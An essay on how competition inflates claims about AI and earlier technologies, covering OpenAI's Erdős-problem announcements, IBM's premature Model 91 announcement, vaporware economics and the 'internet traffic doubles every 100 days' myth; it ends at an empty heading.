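# Hype, overpromising and racing in AI: how competition inflates claims, and what that does to trust and policy

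## What hype, overpromising and an AI race are

Companies and governments are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence, and much of what the public hears about the technology comes from these competitors. A company that needs customers, investors or staff has reasons to describe its systems favorably, and those reasons may be stronger if rivals have overtaken it. If competition does inflate claims, the harm may extend beyond disappointed buyers. Rivals may rush to match capabilities that do not exist. People may stop believing accurate warnings as well as false boasts, and legislators may write rules for imaginary technology or drop rules for existing technology. Each of these steps is conjecture until someone checks it, and everyday terms are too imprecise for that.

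### Hype and overpromises

Hype means publicly shared expectations of a technology that run ahead of the evidence available at the time. Scholars define it differently. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) treats any claim about AI performance or capability as hype if it lacks empirical or rigorous theoretical support. The evidence must come from reproducible research, hold outside the original experiment and match the wording of the claim. A high score on a multiple-choice test, for instance, does not show that a model understands language. *Technology hypes* (Bareis, Roßmann and Bordignon, 2023) focuses on how hype develops over time. It describes attention and confidence rising and then falling, and promoters urging people to act before the chance passes.

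The urgency is a real feature of hype, and Thais's definition leaves it out. But a definition that includes the fall in expectations can't be applied until the fall has happened. The "hype cycle", a consultancy's popular chart of soaring and collapsing expectations, has the same problem. People can apply a test that looks only at the evidence available at the time without waiting for the outcome.

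An overpromise is narrower than hype. It is a specific claim about present ability or future delivery that a particular person or organization makes without sufficient grounds at the time. Many people create hype together, and they can do so without an overpromise, as when newspapers hype the product of a company that has made only modest claims. An overpromise can also fail to generate hype.

What counts as "sufficient" depends on the claim. "We have done this" requires a check that it happened. "We will do this by June" requires a plan and some record of meeting such dates, and "we hope to do this one day" requires very little. Thais's standard suits reports of performance, but nearly every statement about the future would fail it, since no experiment can prove a forecast. Even Bareis and colleagues, who criticize hype, consider it indispensable that people exchange expectations about unproven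 benefits and harms, because societies plan and argue that way. It is therefore reasonable to expect speakers' grounds to match their confidence.

### Races, pressure and trust

A race is a contest in which being first, or ahead, brings a much larger reward than coming second. Most competition is not a race, since the second-best bakery in a town can do perfectly well. Whether AI development is a race depends on the rewards, and several companies might go on selling similar models at a profit for years. A race narrative is the public story that a race is under way and must be won, whether or not the supposed rivals are racing. This story can influence budgets and laws even when a company or country could do well without being first.

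Catch-up pressure is the pressure a competitor faces, when it is seen as behind, to show customers, investors or voters that it is closing the gap. A company can face this pressure even when its technology is level with its rivals', because investors may still think it is behind and value its shares accordingly.

At the end of 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral also build their own models. The best-known Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. Accounts of an AI race between countries are nearly always about the United States and China, and claims about the gap between them conflict.

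Trust is people's willingness to rely on someone, and someone is trustworthy if they deserve that reliance. A fall in trust is not always harmful, because people are right to trust a company less after it has misled them. The harm comes when people also discount speakers who have been careful, or keep relying on one who has not.

### Failed forecasts, optimism, bluff and fraud

Whether a speaker believed a claim and had grounds for it matters more than whether the claim turned out to be right, though people often judge a claim's honesty by the outcome.

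| Kind of claim | Did the speaker believe it? | Were there sufficient grounds at the time? | Is it an overpromise? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest forecast that fails | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sincere optimism | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bluff | No | No | Yes |
| Fraud | No, or did not care | No | Yes, and the law may punish it |

When a good forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it will stay dry three times in ten, so one dry day is not evidence that the forecaster overpromised.

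Optimism and bluff are harder to tell apart, because the speaker uses the same words in both cases. Thais recalls that Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, described self-driving in 2015 as "almost...a solved problem", and that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in 2017 that it could be realised right away. We can't tell from either statement what the speaker privately thought. Internal documents might help, as might a company's conduct, such as whether it spends its own money as if the promise were true. A missed date also gives the speaker evidence against the promise, so anyone who repeats it has weaker grounds than before, even if they sincerely believe it.

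Some inflated claims are less likely to be sincere, because the people making them know they broke the rules to get their results. Thais also cites the Chinese company Baidu, which cheated on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, to get better figures for its marketing. Whether such conduct is also fraud depends on the law, which varies between countries and statutes. Fraud usually requires that someone knowingly or recklessly make a false statement about a fact that matters, and that someone else act on it and suffer a loss as a result. The question of fraud also arises over "AI washing", which means misstating how much AI a product uses or what that AI can do.

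### Two announcements about Erdős problems

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left behind more than a thousand problems. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website that lists them and marks each as solved or open. OpenAI has made two announcements about these problems, seven months apart, one false and one true.

eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) traces how the false claim grew in stages. In mid-October 2025 Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, accurately wrote that a version of the company's GPT-5 model was superhuman at searching the literature, and joked that it had "solved" one problem by noticing that someone had solved it twenty years earlier. Mark Sellke, a mathematician at the company, then reported that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten problems "listed as open", which was also accurate to anyone who knew the list. Kevin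 Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then made the false claim that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". He explained that "open" on the site means only that he personally does not know of a paper with a solution (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*). GPT-5 had found such papers. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing, and Weil deleted the post.

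Weil's statement was an overpromise about present ability. Evidence against it already existed, and Weil could have learned of it by asking Bloom or Sellke, a colleague. It is less clear whether the overpromise was a sincere mistake. According to Sherwood News' *OpenAI claimed a math breakthrough this weekend, only to be smacked down*, Weil admitted the error and explained it as a misreading of Sellke's post, which would make it sincere. Bubeck, by contrast, repeated the claim while knowing what the model had really done, as The Decoder points out, and said afterwards that readers had misunderstood. Marcus, a long-standing critic of the company, does not believe Bubeck's explanation and says so in a scathing post, *Erdosgate*.

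A claim can also fall between mistake and bluff. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) describe how people in AI use words that have both a narrow technical sense and a grander everyday one. The audience hears the grander sense, and the speaker can retreat to the narrow one. They stress that nobody has to intend to deceive, because incentives that reward the ambiguity are enough. "Open" fits this description well, since it has a narrow meaning on Bloom's site but in everyday use means that nobody has an answer. "Found solutions" can likewise mean either worked them out or looked them up.

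The true announcement, on 20 May 2026, concerned a question that Erdős asked in 1946: if you place n points on a plane, how many pairs can lie exactly one unit apart? Erdős showed that a suitably scaled square grid gives about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, for some constant c. As n grows, the extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero, so the count rises only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved this by showing that, for infinitely many n, some arrangement has at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014, which means that doubling the number of points multiplies the number of pairs by about 2.02. The grid corresponds to a simple number system, the Gaussian integers, and the model replaced it with an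 infinite sequence of richer number systems.

This time the claim came with evidence. Sellke, whose post Weil had misread, checked the proof inside the company with a colleague, according to the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity (2026). Nine outside mathematicians, including Bloom, also verified it and wrote up a shorter version, according to The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*. In their companion paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), Bloom calls the solution "both surprising and impressive", and the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers writes that it would have merited acceptance by the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's most selective journals. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a later, computer-checked version, written in 14,831 lines of the proof language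 Lean, that takes only two older theorems as given.

The May result does not excuse Weil's October statement. He was describing what GPT-5 had already done, and a different model's work on a different problem could not make his statement true.

Within a few months, the mathematician Terence Tao reported that a later model had solved an Erdős problem "more or less autonomously". This gives some support to the defence that Weil was right about what mattered, that AI would soon be solving such problems, but Weil had not forecast that. In an interview from the months between the two announcements, summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI manager Weil*, Weil doubted that models were ready for groundbreaking discoveries: "I don't think models are there yet." That now looks too cautious, but it was a fair reading of what Weil could know, and so an honest forecast that failed. Erdős's conjecture was another.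 Nobody had improved on the grid for decades, and mathematicians had proved that the conjecture holds for most other ways of measuring distance in the plane.

The same test applies to people who scoffed. Bloom's correction showed only that ten solutions were old, so anyone who concluded in October that language models could not produce new ones was also claiming more than the evidence supported.

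Readers can also draw false conclusions from a true claim. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Dumbo Could Already Fly* accepts that the disproof is historic but objects to the implication that the new model is a leap in ability. To show a leap, OpenAI would have had to show that older models fail, and another mathematician soon got the publicly available ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to reproduce the result after telling it that a disproof existed. The objection is fair up to a point, but that was a big hint. Gowers admits that he had thought about the problem and it never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture. He suggests that "look for a counterexample" was a much bigger hint than its length implies, because almost everyone believed Erdős.

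When OpenAI later produced a real result, eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* told readers that the claim faced scrutiny because of Weil's October post. A TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem* opened in much the same way. Two news stories are weak evidence about trust, but they show reporters holding an earlier overpromise against a later claim that was sound.

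### From pressure to policy in four steps

The idea that competition corrupts what people say about AI, and in turn what governments do, has four steps: competition creates pressure, people make claims under that pressure, the technology delivers or disappoints, and the public and governments respond. Any of these steps might not hold even if the others do, so each needs its own evidence.

To attribute a claim to competitive pressure, we need evidence of the pressure that predates the claim and is independent of it, such as lost market share, a coming funding round or internal messages. The pressure also has to vary. Competition among AI companies was surely "extremely intense", as Sherwood News wrote in discussing Weil's post, but it was just as intense in the weeks when nobody at OpenAI announced anything false. OpenAI was also not lagging far behind its competitors in October 2025.

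To test the second step, researchers would want to compare companies that are behind with those that are ahead, or the same company at different times, and judge each claim by what its maker could have known when making it. If leaders exaggerate as much as laggards, catch-up pressure is not the cause, but ordinary salesmanship may be.

Judging whether AI claims ended in disappointment or delivery requires a complete list of them, including the ones that came true, and a fixed definition of delivery. A sample of memorable failures would be biased. Companies' own progress reports are also a poor guide, since Bareis and colleagues describe how organisations get locked in by bold promises and then struggle to acknowledge uncomfortable facts. Weil's claim collapsed quickly because Bloom, an outsider, knew exactly what the word "open" meant, but no outsider can check a promise about an unreleased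 system or about 2030 in the same way.

The last step is the hardest to establish. Trust in AI companies can fall because people fear for their jobs or dislike a chief executive, so a survey taken after a broken promise is weak evidence unless the same questions were asked before it, preferably also of people who never heard the promise. For governments, we would need records showing that officials acted because of a claim, not just after it. The order of events can mislead because effects may feed back into their causes. Thais argues that developers, media, public opinion and regulation influence one another in a cycle. A government that responds to a boast from abroad with funding and a deadline puts new pressure on its own companies.

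## Why a company that is behind has reason to overstate

The argument that competition inflates claims has three premises. Making a claim takes little effort, buyers and rivals act on claims before they can check them, and the consequences of being caught come later. When all three hold, a company can profit from a claim it has no grounds for.

Economists call a statement cheap talk if it costs nothing to make and binds nobody, so listeners must judge the speaker's motives. A preannouncement, made before anyone can buy or use the product, often fits this description. Customers could in theory demand a contract that compensates them for missing features, but Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm note in *Vaporware* (2005) that it can be hard to describe unwritten software precisely enough for a court to enforce one. Still, a preannouncement can cost a company sales of its existing products. Wu, Balasubramanian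 and Mahajan, in *When Is a Preannounced New Product Likely to Be Delayed?* (2004), give the example of Osborne Computer, which announced its next machine too early. Customers stopped buying its current ones, and the company filed for bankruptcy.

There is some evidence that customers do wait. Choi and colleagues cite a study by David Dranove and Neil Gandal, who found that the announcement of a rival disc format called DIVX slowed the adoption of DVDs. When IBM announced a disk-drive system for mainframe computers, sales at EMC, the market leader, went flat. Waiting makes sense if a purchase is expensive and the buyer will be stuck with it for years. It makes less sense for a chatbot subscription that the buyer can cancel next month, so the premise that customers wait is probably weaker for much of what AI companies sell to consumers than for large corporate contracts.

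By the time a promised product is late, the company has already benefited because customers waited for it instead of buying from a competitor. A product that arrives much later than promised, or never, is called vaporware, whether the company lied or met an honest delay.

A market leader may also want customers to wait for its next model, but a company that is behind has more reason to overstate. It loses customers for as long as it has nothing comparable to sell, and it has fewer current sales to lose if customers decide to wait. It may also doubt that it will survive long enough to face the consequences of a lie.

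### IBM and the Control Data 6600

IBM had almost three-quarters of the American computer industry's sales in 1968, according to Time's *Computers*. Yet for most of that decade, a much smaller company, Control Data, made the fastest computer. Its 6600, designed by Seymour Cray, could execute three million instructions a second, and no computer was faster until Cray's next machine in 1969. The Computer History Museum's *CDC 6600's Five Year Reign* tells the story from Control Data's side.

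Control Data presented the 6600 at a press conference in August 1963. Within days IBM's chairman, Thomas Watson Jr., wrote a furious memo. He had heard that Control Data's laboratory employed 34 people, "including the janitor". He compared this with IBM's vast development effort and wrote, "I fail to understand why we have lost our industry leadership position". Seymour Cray, the 6600's designer, replied that Watson seemed to have answered his own question, as quoted in *The Wrong Computer* in Invention & Technology.

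The memo is unusually good evidence of catch-up pressure, because Watson wrote it more than a year before IBM announced the machine that was supposed to beat the 6600. *Historical Narrative The 1960s* (1980), an exhibit giving IBM's side of the government's later antitrust case, recounts that IBM's executives met in Wyoming in September 1963 and discussed how to "catch up to and surpass CDC". They told one division to move as fast as possible on a supercomputer called Project X, and a month later Watson wrote that IBM needed to have the most powerful machine on the market.

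IBM had begun work on Project X in 1961, with deliveries planned for 1966 or 1967, and government laboratories were asking for faster machines, so it had not invented the project to spoil Control Data's sales. IBM also showed some restraint when it launched its System/360 family of computers in April 1964. It mentioned the supercomputer only in a footnote, because the executive responsible didn't think the work had progressed far enough.

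That restraint lasted four months. IBM announced a supercomputer called the Model 92 in August and the Model 91 in November. According to Smotherman's chronology, *IBM Advanced Computing Systems*, the Model 91 had cheaper memory so that it could compete more directly with the 6600. IBM's product-testing group did not support the announcements because it could not yet run its standard tests, so management relied on the judgment of its senior engineers. IBM later said that it had to consult customers while designing such an advanced machine, which meant disclosing its plans before there was anything to test.

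In 1965 the engineers found a fault they called the "cracked stripe problem", which appeared only when enough components were running together in a working machine. IBM delivered the first of the supercomputers nine months late. The first Model 91 went to NASA in October 1967, almost three years after the announcement, and IBM withdrew the product the following July. It had built 15 Model 91s, including four for its own use, and two of a related model for NASA. Control Data built 94 machines across the 6600 and the closely related 6700. According to the Computer History Museum, IBM never shipped its "6600 killer". That is true of the Model 92, but IBM did ship the Model 91.

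Watts Humphrey, who became IBM's director of programming in those years, told Booch in *An Interview with Watts Humphrey, Part 8* that on his first day he received an announcement of software for the Model 91. The programmers were only just starting work on the software and had never seen the announcement. Humphrey called it fictitious and made the marketing department withdraw it. This caused an uproar, because IBM was bidding against Control Data for several large government contracts and could offer the machine on ordinary commercial terms only if it had announced the software as a product. His colleagues were about to criticize him for it when an engineer walked in and reported the cracked stripes. Humphrey was recalling this decades later and comes out of the story well, but he was describing his own employer's misconduct.

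The hardware announcement was closer to sincere optimism than to bluff, because IBM was spending its own money on the machine and had some technical grounds for thinking it would work. The software announcement was an overpromise. IBM had no plan behind it, and whoever wrote it could have learned that by asking the programmers.

It is uncertain how much the announcements hurt Control Data. Time reported that many potential customers held off buying the 6600 and that Control Data lost "as many as 50 sales", which would have raised its total by about half. Time also reported that debugging the 6600 had taken longer than expected and that Control Data was already losing money, so some customers may have hesitated for other reasons.

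In December 1968 Control Data sued IBM, alleging 37 violations of antitrust law. One complaint was that IBM had misrepresented the "status and performance" of machines it announced prematurely. IBM promised to fight the suit and called Control Data a "spectacularly successful competitor". The companies settled in 1973, and Control Data bought IBM's computer-services subsidiary as part of the deal, according to Reason's *IBM* (1974). The Computer History Museum values the subsidiary and a cash payment together at more than $600 million. The companies also agreed to destroy the database in which Control Data's lawyers had organised IBM's documents. This infuriated the Justice Department and other companies that were suing IBM, according to Hagley Library's *Control Data Corporation v. IBM*.

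Because of the settlement, no court in that case ruled on whether the Model 91 announcement was dishonest, and we can't tell how much of the money IBM paid was for that complaint. The payment came more than eight years after the announcement, long after the customers who had waited for a Model 91 had made their purchases.

### A bluff aimed at rivals

In *Truth or Consequences* (2001), Barry Bayus, Sanjay Jain and Ambar Rao model a company that announces a product to discourage a rival from developing a competing one. The rival doesn't know how costly development is for the company. If the rival believes the company can bring out a product soon, it may decide its own version isn't worth building.

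A false announcement carries a penalty, so a company gains from bluffing only if scaring off the rival is worth more than the penalty. Bayus and colleagues conclude that companies with intermediate development costs are the ones that bluff. A company with low costs can deliver on time and doesn't need to bluff, while for one with very high costs the bluff isn't worth the penalty. In their model, the companies likely to exaggerate most are therefore those strong enough to be believed but unable to deliver on time, rather than the weakest.

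Choi and colleagues object that this model simply assumes the penalty. They wanted to explain where it comes from.

### A lie to buyers who will remember

In the model of Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm, a company releases two products, one after the other, each of high or low quality. Companies differ in ability, which is the chance that any given product will be of high quality. A company knows its own ability, but buyers know only how ability is spread across companies. Before each launch, the company learns the product's quality and makes an announcement. Each buyer then either buys another company's existing product or waits for the new one, and the company always earns more when more buyers wait.

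By the time of its second product, the company has no future sales to protect, so it would claim high quality whatever the truth, and buyers ignore the claim. If the first product is good, the company says so. If it is poor, claiming that it is good persuades some buyers to wait for it, but they discover the lie at launch, and fewer will wait for the second product. An able company loses more this way, because its second product will probably be good and more profitable. A company therefore lies about a poor first product only if its ability is below a certain level.

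An illustration with invented numbers shows how the cut-off moves. Suppose that lying about a poor product gains a company 10 now, and that being caught costs it 20 times p, where p is its chance of a good next product. The cost comes later, so the company multiplies it by a discount factor d, which is how much it values a future gain compared with the same gain today. It lies if

10 > d × 20 × p, or equivalently p < 0.5 / d.

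With d = 0.9, companies whose chance of a good next product is below about 0.56 lie, and the rest tell the truth. With d = 0.5, every company whose chance is below 1 lies. With d below 0.5, even a company certain of a good next product lies.

The illustration holds the gain and the cost fixed, but in the full model they depend on what buyers believe. Suppose that abilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that buyers know companies below 0.5 always boast. Before hearing anything, they give a new product a 50% chance of being good. A claim of high quality raises this only to 57%, because so many weak companies make the same claim. If the product then turns out to be poor, buyers give the company's next one a 22% chance. Had the company admitted that the product was poor, they would have given the next one a 67% chance, since only the more able companies make such admissions. (These percentages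 come from putting the invented numbers into the formulas of Choi and colleagues.)

The discount factor is usually a measure of patience, but Choi and colleagues note that it can also stand for how important the second product is compared with the first. If the next market will be larger than this one, d can exceed 1, and it is possible that every company tells the truth. The belief that the present round decides everything does the opposite. An executive who thinks that the winner will take the whole market, and that the losers will have no next product to sell, has little reason to protect the company's reputation for that next product. In the model, this executive is already in the final round, where everyone boasts and nobody listens. (Such an executive may also be tempted to skimp on safety, but that is a separate matter.)

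The belief has this effect even if it is false, so a race narrative can make companies less honest even where there is no real race. But an AI company that expects to raise money from the same investors every year has a reason to keep d high.

The model is about ability, though, and a company with excellent engineers can be behind because it started late. Choi and colleagues would expect such a company to admit that its first product is poor. Being behind makes lying more attractive if it reflects low ability or makes the company doubt that it has a future.

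### How late was the software?

Bayus and colleagues also examined 123 software products from 1985 to 1995 that companies had announced in advance. Of these, 47% were more than three months late, and the average delay was 3.5 months. They found no correlation between the length of the delay and how far ahead the company had announced the product.

The products that companies announced furthest ahead were not the ones that ran latest. If companies were simply bad at forecasting, they should have been, because it is harder to predict what will happen in two years than in two months. This suggests that something else was at work, and deliberate bluffing is one possible explanation. But a cautious company might allow extra time when it announces a product far ahead, which would also hide the correlation. Or programmers might find most of the serious faults in the last weeks before release, however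 long ago the marketing department set the date.

The 47% figure is not remarkable, because software projects also run late when there is nobody to deceive. Wu and colleagues cite a 1995 survey of 8,000 American software projects, in which 84% failed to finish on time, on budget or with all their features, and more than 30% were cancelled. The survey covered software projects in general, not just publicly announced products.

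Wu and colleagues came closer to testing whether competition matters. They surveyed marketing managers at computer and telecommunications companies and received usable answers about 113 preannounced products. About 70% had been late, by an average of 9.3 weeks. Delays were longer when the company had announced the product to answer or preempt a competitor, and when the product was more innovative. They were shorter where departments worked well together. The data were self-reported by the minority of managers who replied, and managers may not admit to a bluff even in an anonymous survey.

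Even if the link with competition is real, it has two possible explanations. A company may announce a product it doesn't intend to deliver on time, only to stop customers from leaving. Or it may react in a hurry and announce something its engineers have barely thought through, while sincerely believing it will meet the date. Both lead to overpromises, so competition can inflate claims without anyone lying. Wu and colleagues consider intent very difficult to prove without evidence such as internal emails or a record of a meeting.

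### Can reputation keep companies honest?

Franklin Fisher, an economist who had testified for IBM in the government's antitrust case, defended preannouncements in a 1983 book with John McGowan and Joen Greenwood. They argued that customers are better off with more information, and even a mistaken announcement helps if the company made it in good faith. In their view, only a deliberate falsehood could harm competition, and this was highly improbable because broken promises "lead quickly to a loss of credibility and sales".

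Broken promises appear to be expensive. Kevin Hendricks and Vinod Singhal studied 101 companies that had missed a launch date for a new product and found that announcing the delay reduced a company's market value by 5.25% on average, or about $119 million in 1991 dollars. An honest company would also have lost some of that value, since a late product earns less. The figure also leaves out whatever the company gained while its customers were waiting, so it doesn't show whether bluffing is profitable.

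The model of Choi and colleagues supports half of Fisher's argument. They disagree that lying is improbable, since less able companies lie routinely in their model. But they prove that buyers are still better off, on average, than if the government banned preannouncements. Buyers know that weak companies boast, so they discount what they hear but still learn something. They learn more later, when they can distinguish a company that lied about a poor product from one that admitted it. The company itself may gain or lose from preannouncements, and in some cases it would earn more if nobody could make them.

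This result assumes that buyers know exactly how much to discount companies' claims, but real buyers may use cruder rules. Wu and colleagues quote a technology manager who refused to buy the first version of any software, which hurts careful companies as well as careless ones. Even the rational buyers in the illustration gave a truthful claim of high quality only a 57% chance of being true, so a company with a good product loses sales because other companies exaggerate.

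The result also assumes that one customer's choice doesn't affect another's, as Choi and colleagues acknowledge. But many people choose software because others use it. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner showed in 1986 that in such markets even a truthful announcement can do harm. The customers who wait for the new product are well informed and get what they want, but by waiting they may cause the older technology to fail, which hurts the people who already own it. A false announcement could cause the same harm even if the new product is no better.

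Companies may also keep quiet or tell the truth even when they don't fear punishment. *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* models an established company that isn't sure whether a new market is worth entering and wants to keep a rival out. Announcing a product may scare the rival off, but it also suggests that the company expects the market to be profitable. If the company is known to judge markets well, this is useful information for the rival, so the company may prefer to say nothing. It tells the truth when it judges markets well and would gain a lot of demand by announcing early, and bluffs when its judgment is poor and the gain in demand is small.

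### Small companies and dominant ones

Economists disagree about which companies gain most from vaporware. Bayus and colleagues associate it with dominant companies that want to keep rivals out. Another paper called *Vaporware* (Bao, 2008) finds that it benefits only a company with a sufficiently small market share, and only if the promised product is a large enough improvement. An announcement leads customers across the whole market to put off buying, which is what ruined Osborne, and a company that already makes most of the sales would mainly be delaying its own.

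The survey by Wu and colleagues gives Bao some support. Dominant companies had somewhat shorter delays, though the statistical evidence for this was weak. Dominant companies also have more reason to fear antitrust lawyers. But short delays don't prove honesty, because a large company may have more engineers to put on a late project.

When IBM announced the Model 91, it was a dominant company, but in supercomputers it was behind Control Data, a much smaller one. IBM had withdrawn its previous supercomputer, Stretch, from sale in 1961, so customers who waited for a Model 91 were mostly postponing a purchase from Control Data. Bao's argument depends on how much a company already sells of the kind of product it announces, and even a very large company may sell little of it. Apple was in much the same position in 2024 when it announced an upgrade to Siri. It dominated the market for expensive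 phones but had fallen behind in AI assistants.

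## How one company's claim spreads to its rivals and to governments

When a company makes a claim about a technology, others may repeat it, base targets on it and spend money because of it. Sociologists of expectations study how such statements about a technology's future win support for it and so help determine what people build.

In 1993 the sociologist Harro van Lente described a "promise-requirement cycle". It starts with a general promise, such as that a new kind of network will carry far more data than existing ones. The promise attracts investors, customers and officials, who turn it into specific requirements, such as a certain capacity by a certain year, and then compare results with those requirements. Good results bring the promoters more support. If the results are poor, supporters may tolerate them for a while, and the promoters revise or withdraw the promise. Then the cycle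 begins again.

Requirements that start with one company can spread to its rivals. If investors have heard that one network is growing tenfold a year, they will ask a competitor why it plans only to double. The competitor can match the target or argue that it is wrong, though that argument may sound like an excuse. The competitor is under pressure to catch up even if it is behind only in what it has promised.

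Claims can become exaggerated in this way without anyone lying. One person accurately reports how fast a single company grew in an exceptional year. Someone else repeats the figure but forgets to mention the year, and a third person assumes the whole industry is growing that fast. Companies invest because they believe the figure, and outsiders then treat the investment as evidence for it.

### "Doubling every 100 days"

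In the late 1990s many people in business and government believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Dreazen, in *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut* (2002), traced the figure to UUNet, a subsidiary of the telecoms group WorldCom and one of the largest carriers of long-distance internet traffic. The figure first appeared formally in a 1997 white paper by the software company Inktomi, which quoted UUNet's chief scientist, Mike O'Dell, on a coming "capacity crunch".

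The figure had been roughly right for a short time. Coffman and Odlyzko (1999), in *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet*, estimated that traffic grew about 100-fold over 1995 and 1996, doubling every 110 days. In 1997 traffic went back to doubling about once a year, as it had in the early 1990s. Inktomi's data stopped at the end of 1996.

In April 1998 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *The Emerging Digital Economy* brought the figure to a much larger audience. On page 8 officials attributed it to UUNet as an estimate and cited the Inktomi paper, but in the introduction they simply stated that traffic "has been doubling every 100 days". The Associated Press reported this as something "the government said". A month later a newspaper columnist wrote that quotations from the report had "ricocheted through mass media" and that this line had "stuck" (Curt, 1998, *Internet Info for Real People*).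 According to Dreazen, WorldCom was the only source for the figure at both the Commerce Department and the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecoms.

UUNet's own staff were often talking about capacity, the amount of data a network could carry, rather than traffic, the amount it actually carried. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who worked at AT&T's research laboratory during the boom, later collected their statements. Odlyzko (2010) told a mailing list of network engineers that for most of the period from 1997 to 2001, O'Dell and John Sidgmore, who ran WorldCom's internet business, meant only UUNet's capacity. Sidgmore told a conference in 1998 that UUNet was growing faster than its competitors and so taking a larger share of the market. At the same session, Bob Lucky, another industry insider, asked him about traffic growth. Sidgmore answered about capacity, apparently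 thinking that was the question.

The capacity figures were hard to interpret. In May 2000 O'Dell said that UUNet's capacity, measured in "OC12-miles", doubled every four months. That unit combines link speed with link length. Frank Coluccio (2010) pointed out on the mailing list that companies differed in how full they let a link become before adding another, so nobody could have worked out the traffic even if every large carrier had disclosed its equipment.

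### The arithmetic

Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 12.5-fold in one year and nearly 2,000-fold in three years, compared with eightfold in three years for traffic that doubles annually.

The popular version, a doubling every three months, is even faster. Odlyzko calculated in *Internet growth* that traffic would have grown 16-fold a year at that rate, or almost 17 million-fold between the end of 1994 and the end of 2000. Long-distance internet links in the United States carried about 15 terabytes a month at the start of that period, so by the end each of the world's 500 million internet users (a generous estimate) would have needed to generate 1.5 million bits of traffic a second, day and night. Most had modems that could handle at most 28,000 bits a second, and used them for less than an hour a day.

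Telecoms companies still acted on the claim, and more than a dozen built expensive networks. In late 2000 James Crowe, the head of the fibre company Level 3, told financial analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months, and that this proved the supply of fibre in the United States could not meet demand. According to Odlyzko's *What caused the telecom crash*, the total mileage of long-distance fibre grew fivefold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, and better equipment allowed each fibre to carry 100 times as much. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, while demand grew about fourfold.

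Demand grew so little partly because the internet was still a small part of the network. At the end of 1997 it accounted for about 10% of long-distance bandwidth and was growing by 100% a year. Private data networks had 45% and were growing by 40%, and telephone calls had the other 45% and were growing by 10%. If demand was split in the same proportions, then after four years it would have multiplied by

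0.10 × 2^4 + 0.45 × 1.4^4 + 0.45 × 1.1^4 ≈ 1.6 + 1.7 + 0.7 = 4.0.

If the internet's share had doubled every 100 days, total demand would have grown about 2,500-fold, and 500 times the capacity would have been far too little. Investors who believed the figure decided reasonably, but on a false premise that they could have checked. Dreazen quotes a former official, Kevin Werbach, who objected to blaming the source of the figure: "Nobody forced these companies to build so many redundant networks."

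### Why rivals kept quiet

In 2010 Odlyzko asked members of the North American Network Operators' Group what they remembered about the Internet bubble. In his summary of the replies, he distinguished two groups. People who had joined the industry late, especially at small companies, tended to believe the figure because their own traffic was growing so fast. One respondent's employer had gone from 1 megabit a second to more than 1,000 in about two years. Engineers at large networks could see how much data UUNet exchanged with other networks, and they talked to salespeople and equipment suppliers. By the late 1990s they had concluded that the figure was false, but they didn't say so publicly.

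Senior managers at Genuity, a smaller competitor, decided not to contradict the claim because outsiders might suspect that Genuity was losing market share. Any company that says the market is growing slowly risks giving the impression that only its own business is growing slowly. Other engineers kept quiet out of loyalty to colleagues in a small profession. Some found the claim useful when asking their own managers for money, because managers were less likely to examine an expansion plan closely if they believed the internet was growing explosively.

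At the end of 2000, Odlyzko met managers and engineers from WorldNet, AT&T's internet service, who had been telling customers that internet traffic as a whole grew tenfold a year. Some customers had asked why researchers at AT&T's own laboratory said it only doubled. Odlyzko convinced the WorldNet staff, who agreed to stop repeating the claim, but many of them seemed disappointed. This surprised him, because AT&T's own traffic was growing about fourfold a year, which meant its market share was doubling. The staff had believed they were falling behind, and that belief had helped them obtain resources.

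This is the clearest evidence in the story that an inflated claim can put pressure on a rival to catch up. But it comes from one participant's account of one meeting, and Odlyzko had spent years arguing that the claim was a myth.

The engineers even remember O'Dell's claim differently. One member of the list cited a 2001 newsletter that quoted him as saying traffic had doubled every 100 days in the late 1990s. Randy Bush, another member, remembered O'Dell saying it doubled every nine months, and reported that O'Dell remembered it that way too. Odlyzko had never seen the nine-month figure in anything from UUNet, but he had an email from late 2000 in which O'Dell wrote that traffic doubled every year while capacity grew eightfold. Jessica Yu recalled that the 100-day figure described UUNet's traffic and came from real statistics. She thought it was unfair to assume that anyone had deliberately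 misled the public.

Yu may be right about the original claim, but a later version is harder to defend. In September 2000, UUNet's chief operating officer, Kevin Boyne, told the *Washington Post* that internet "usage" had doubled every three months for five years. "Usage" can't mean capacity, and the statement was false for most of that period. WorldCom's Vint Cerf, one of the internet's early architects, later conceded that traffic had never grown that fast but called the company's figure "an honest characterization" of the demand it was seeing. By then WorldCom had admitted to billions of dollars in accounting irregularities, which is a reason to treat its explanations with caution but doesn't show that the traffic claim was a lie.

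### Promises too distant to check

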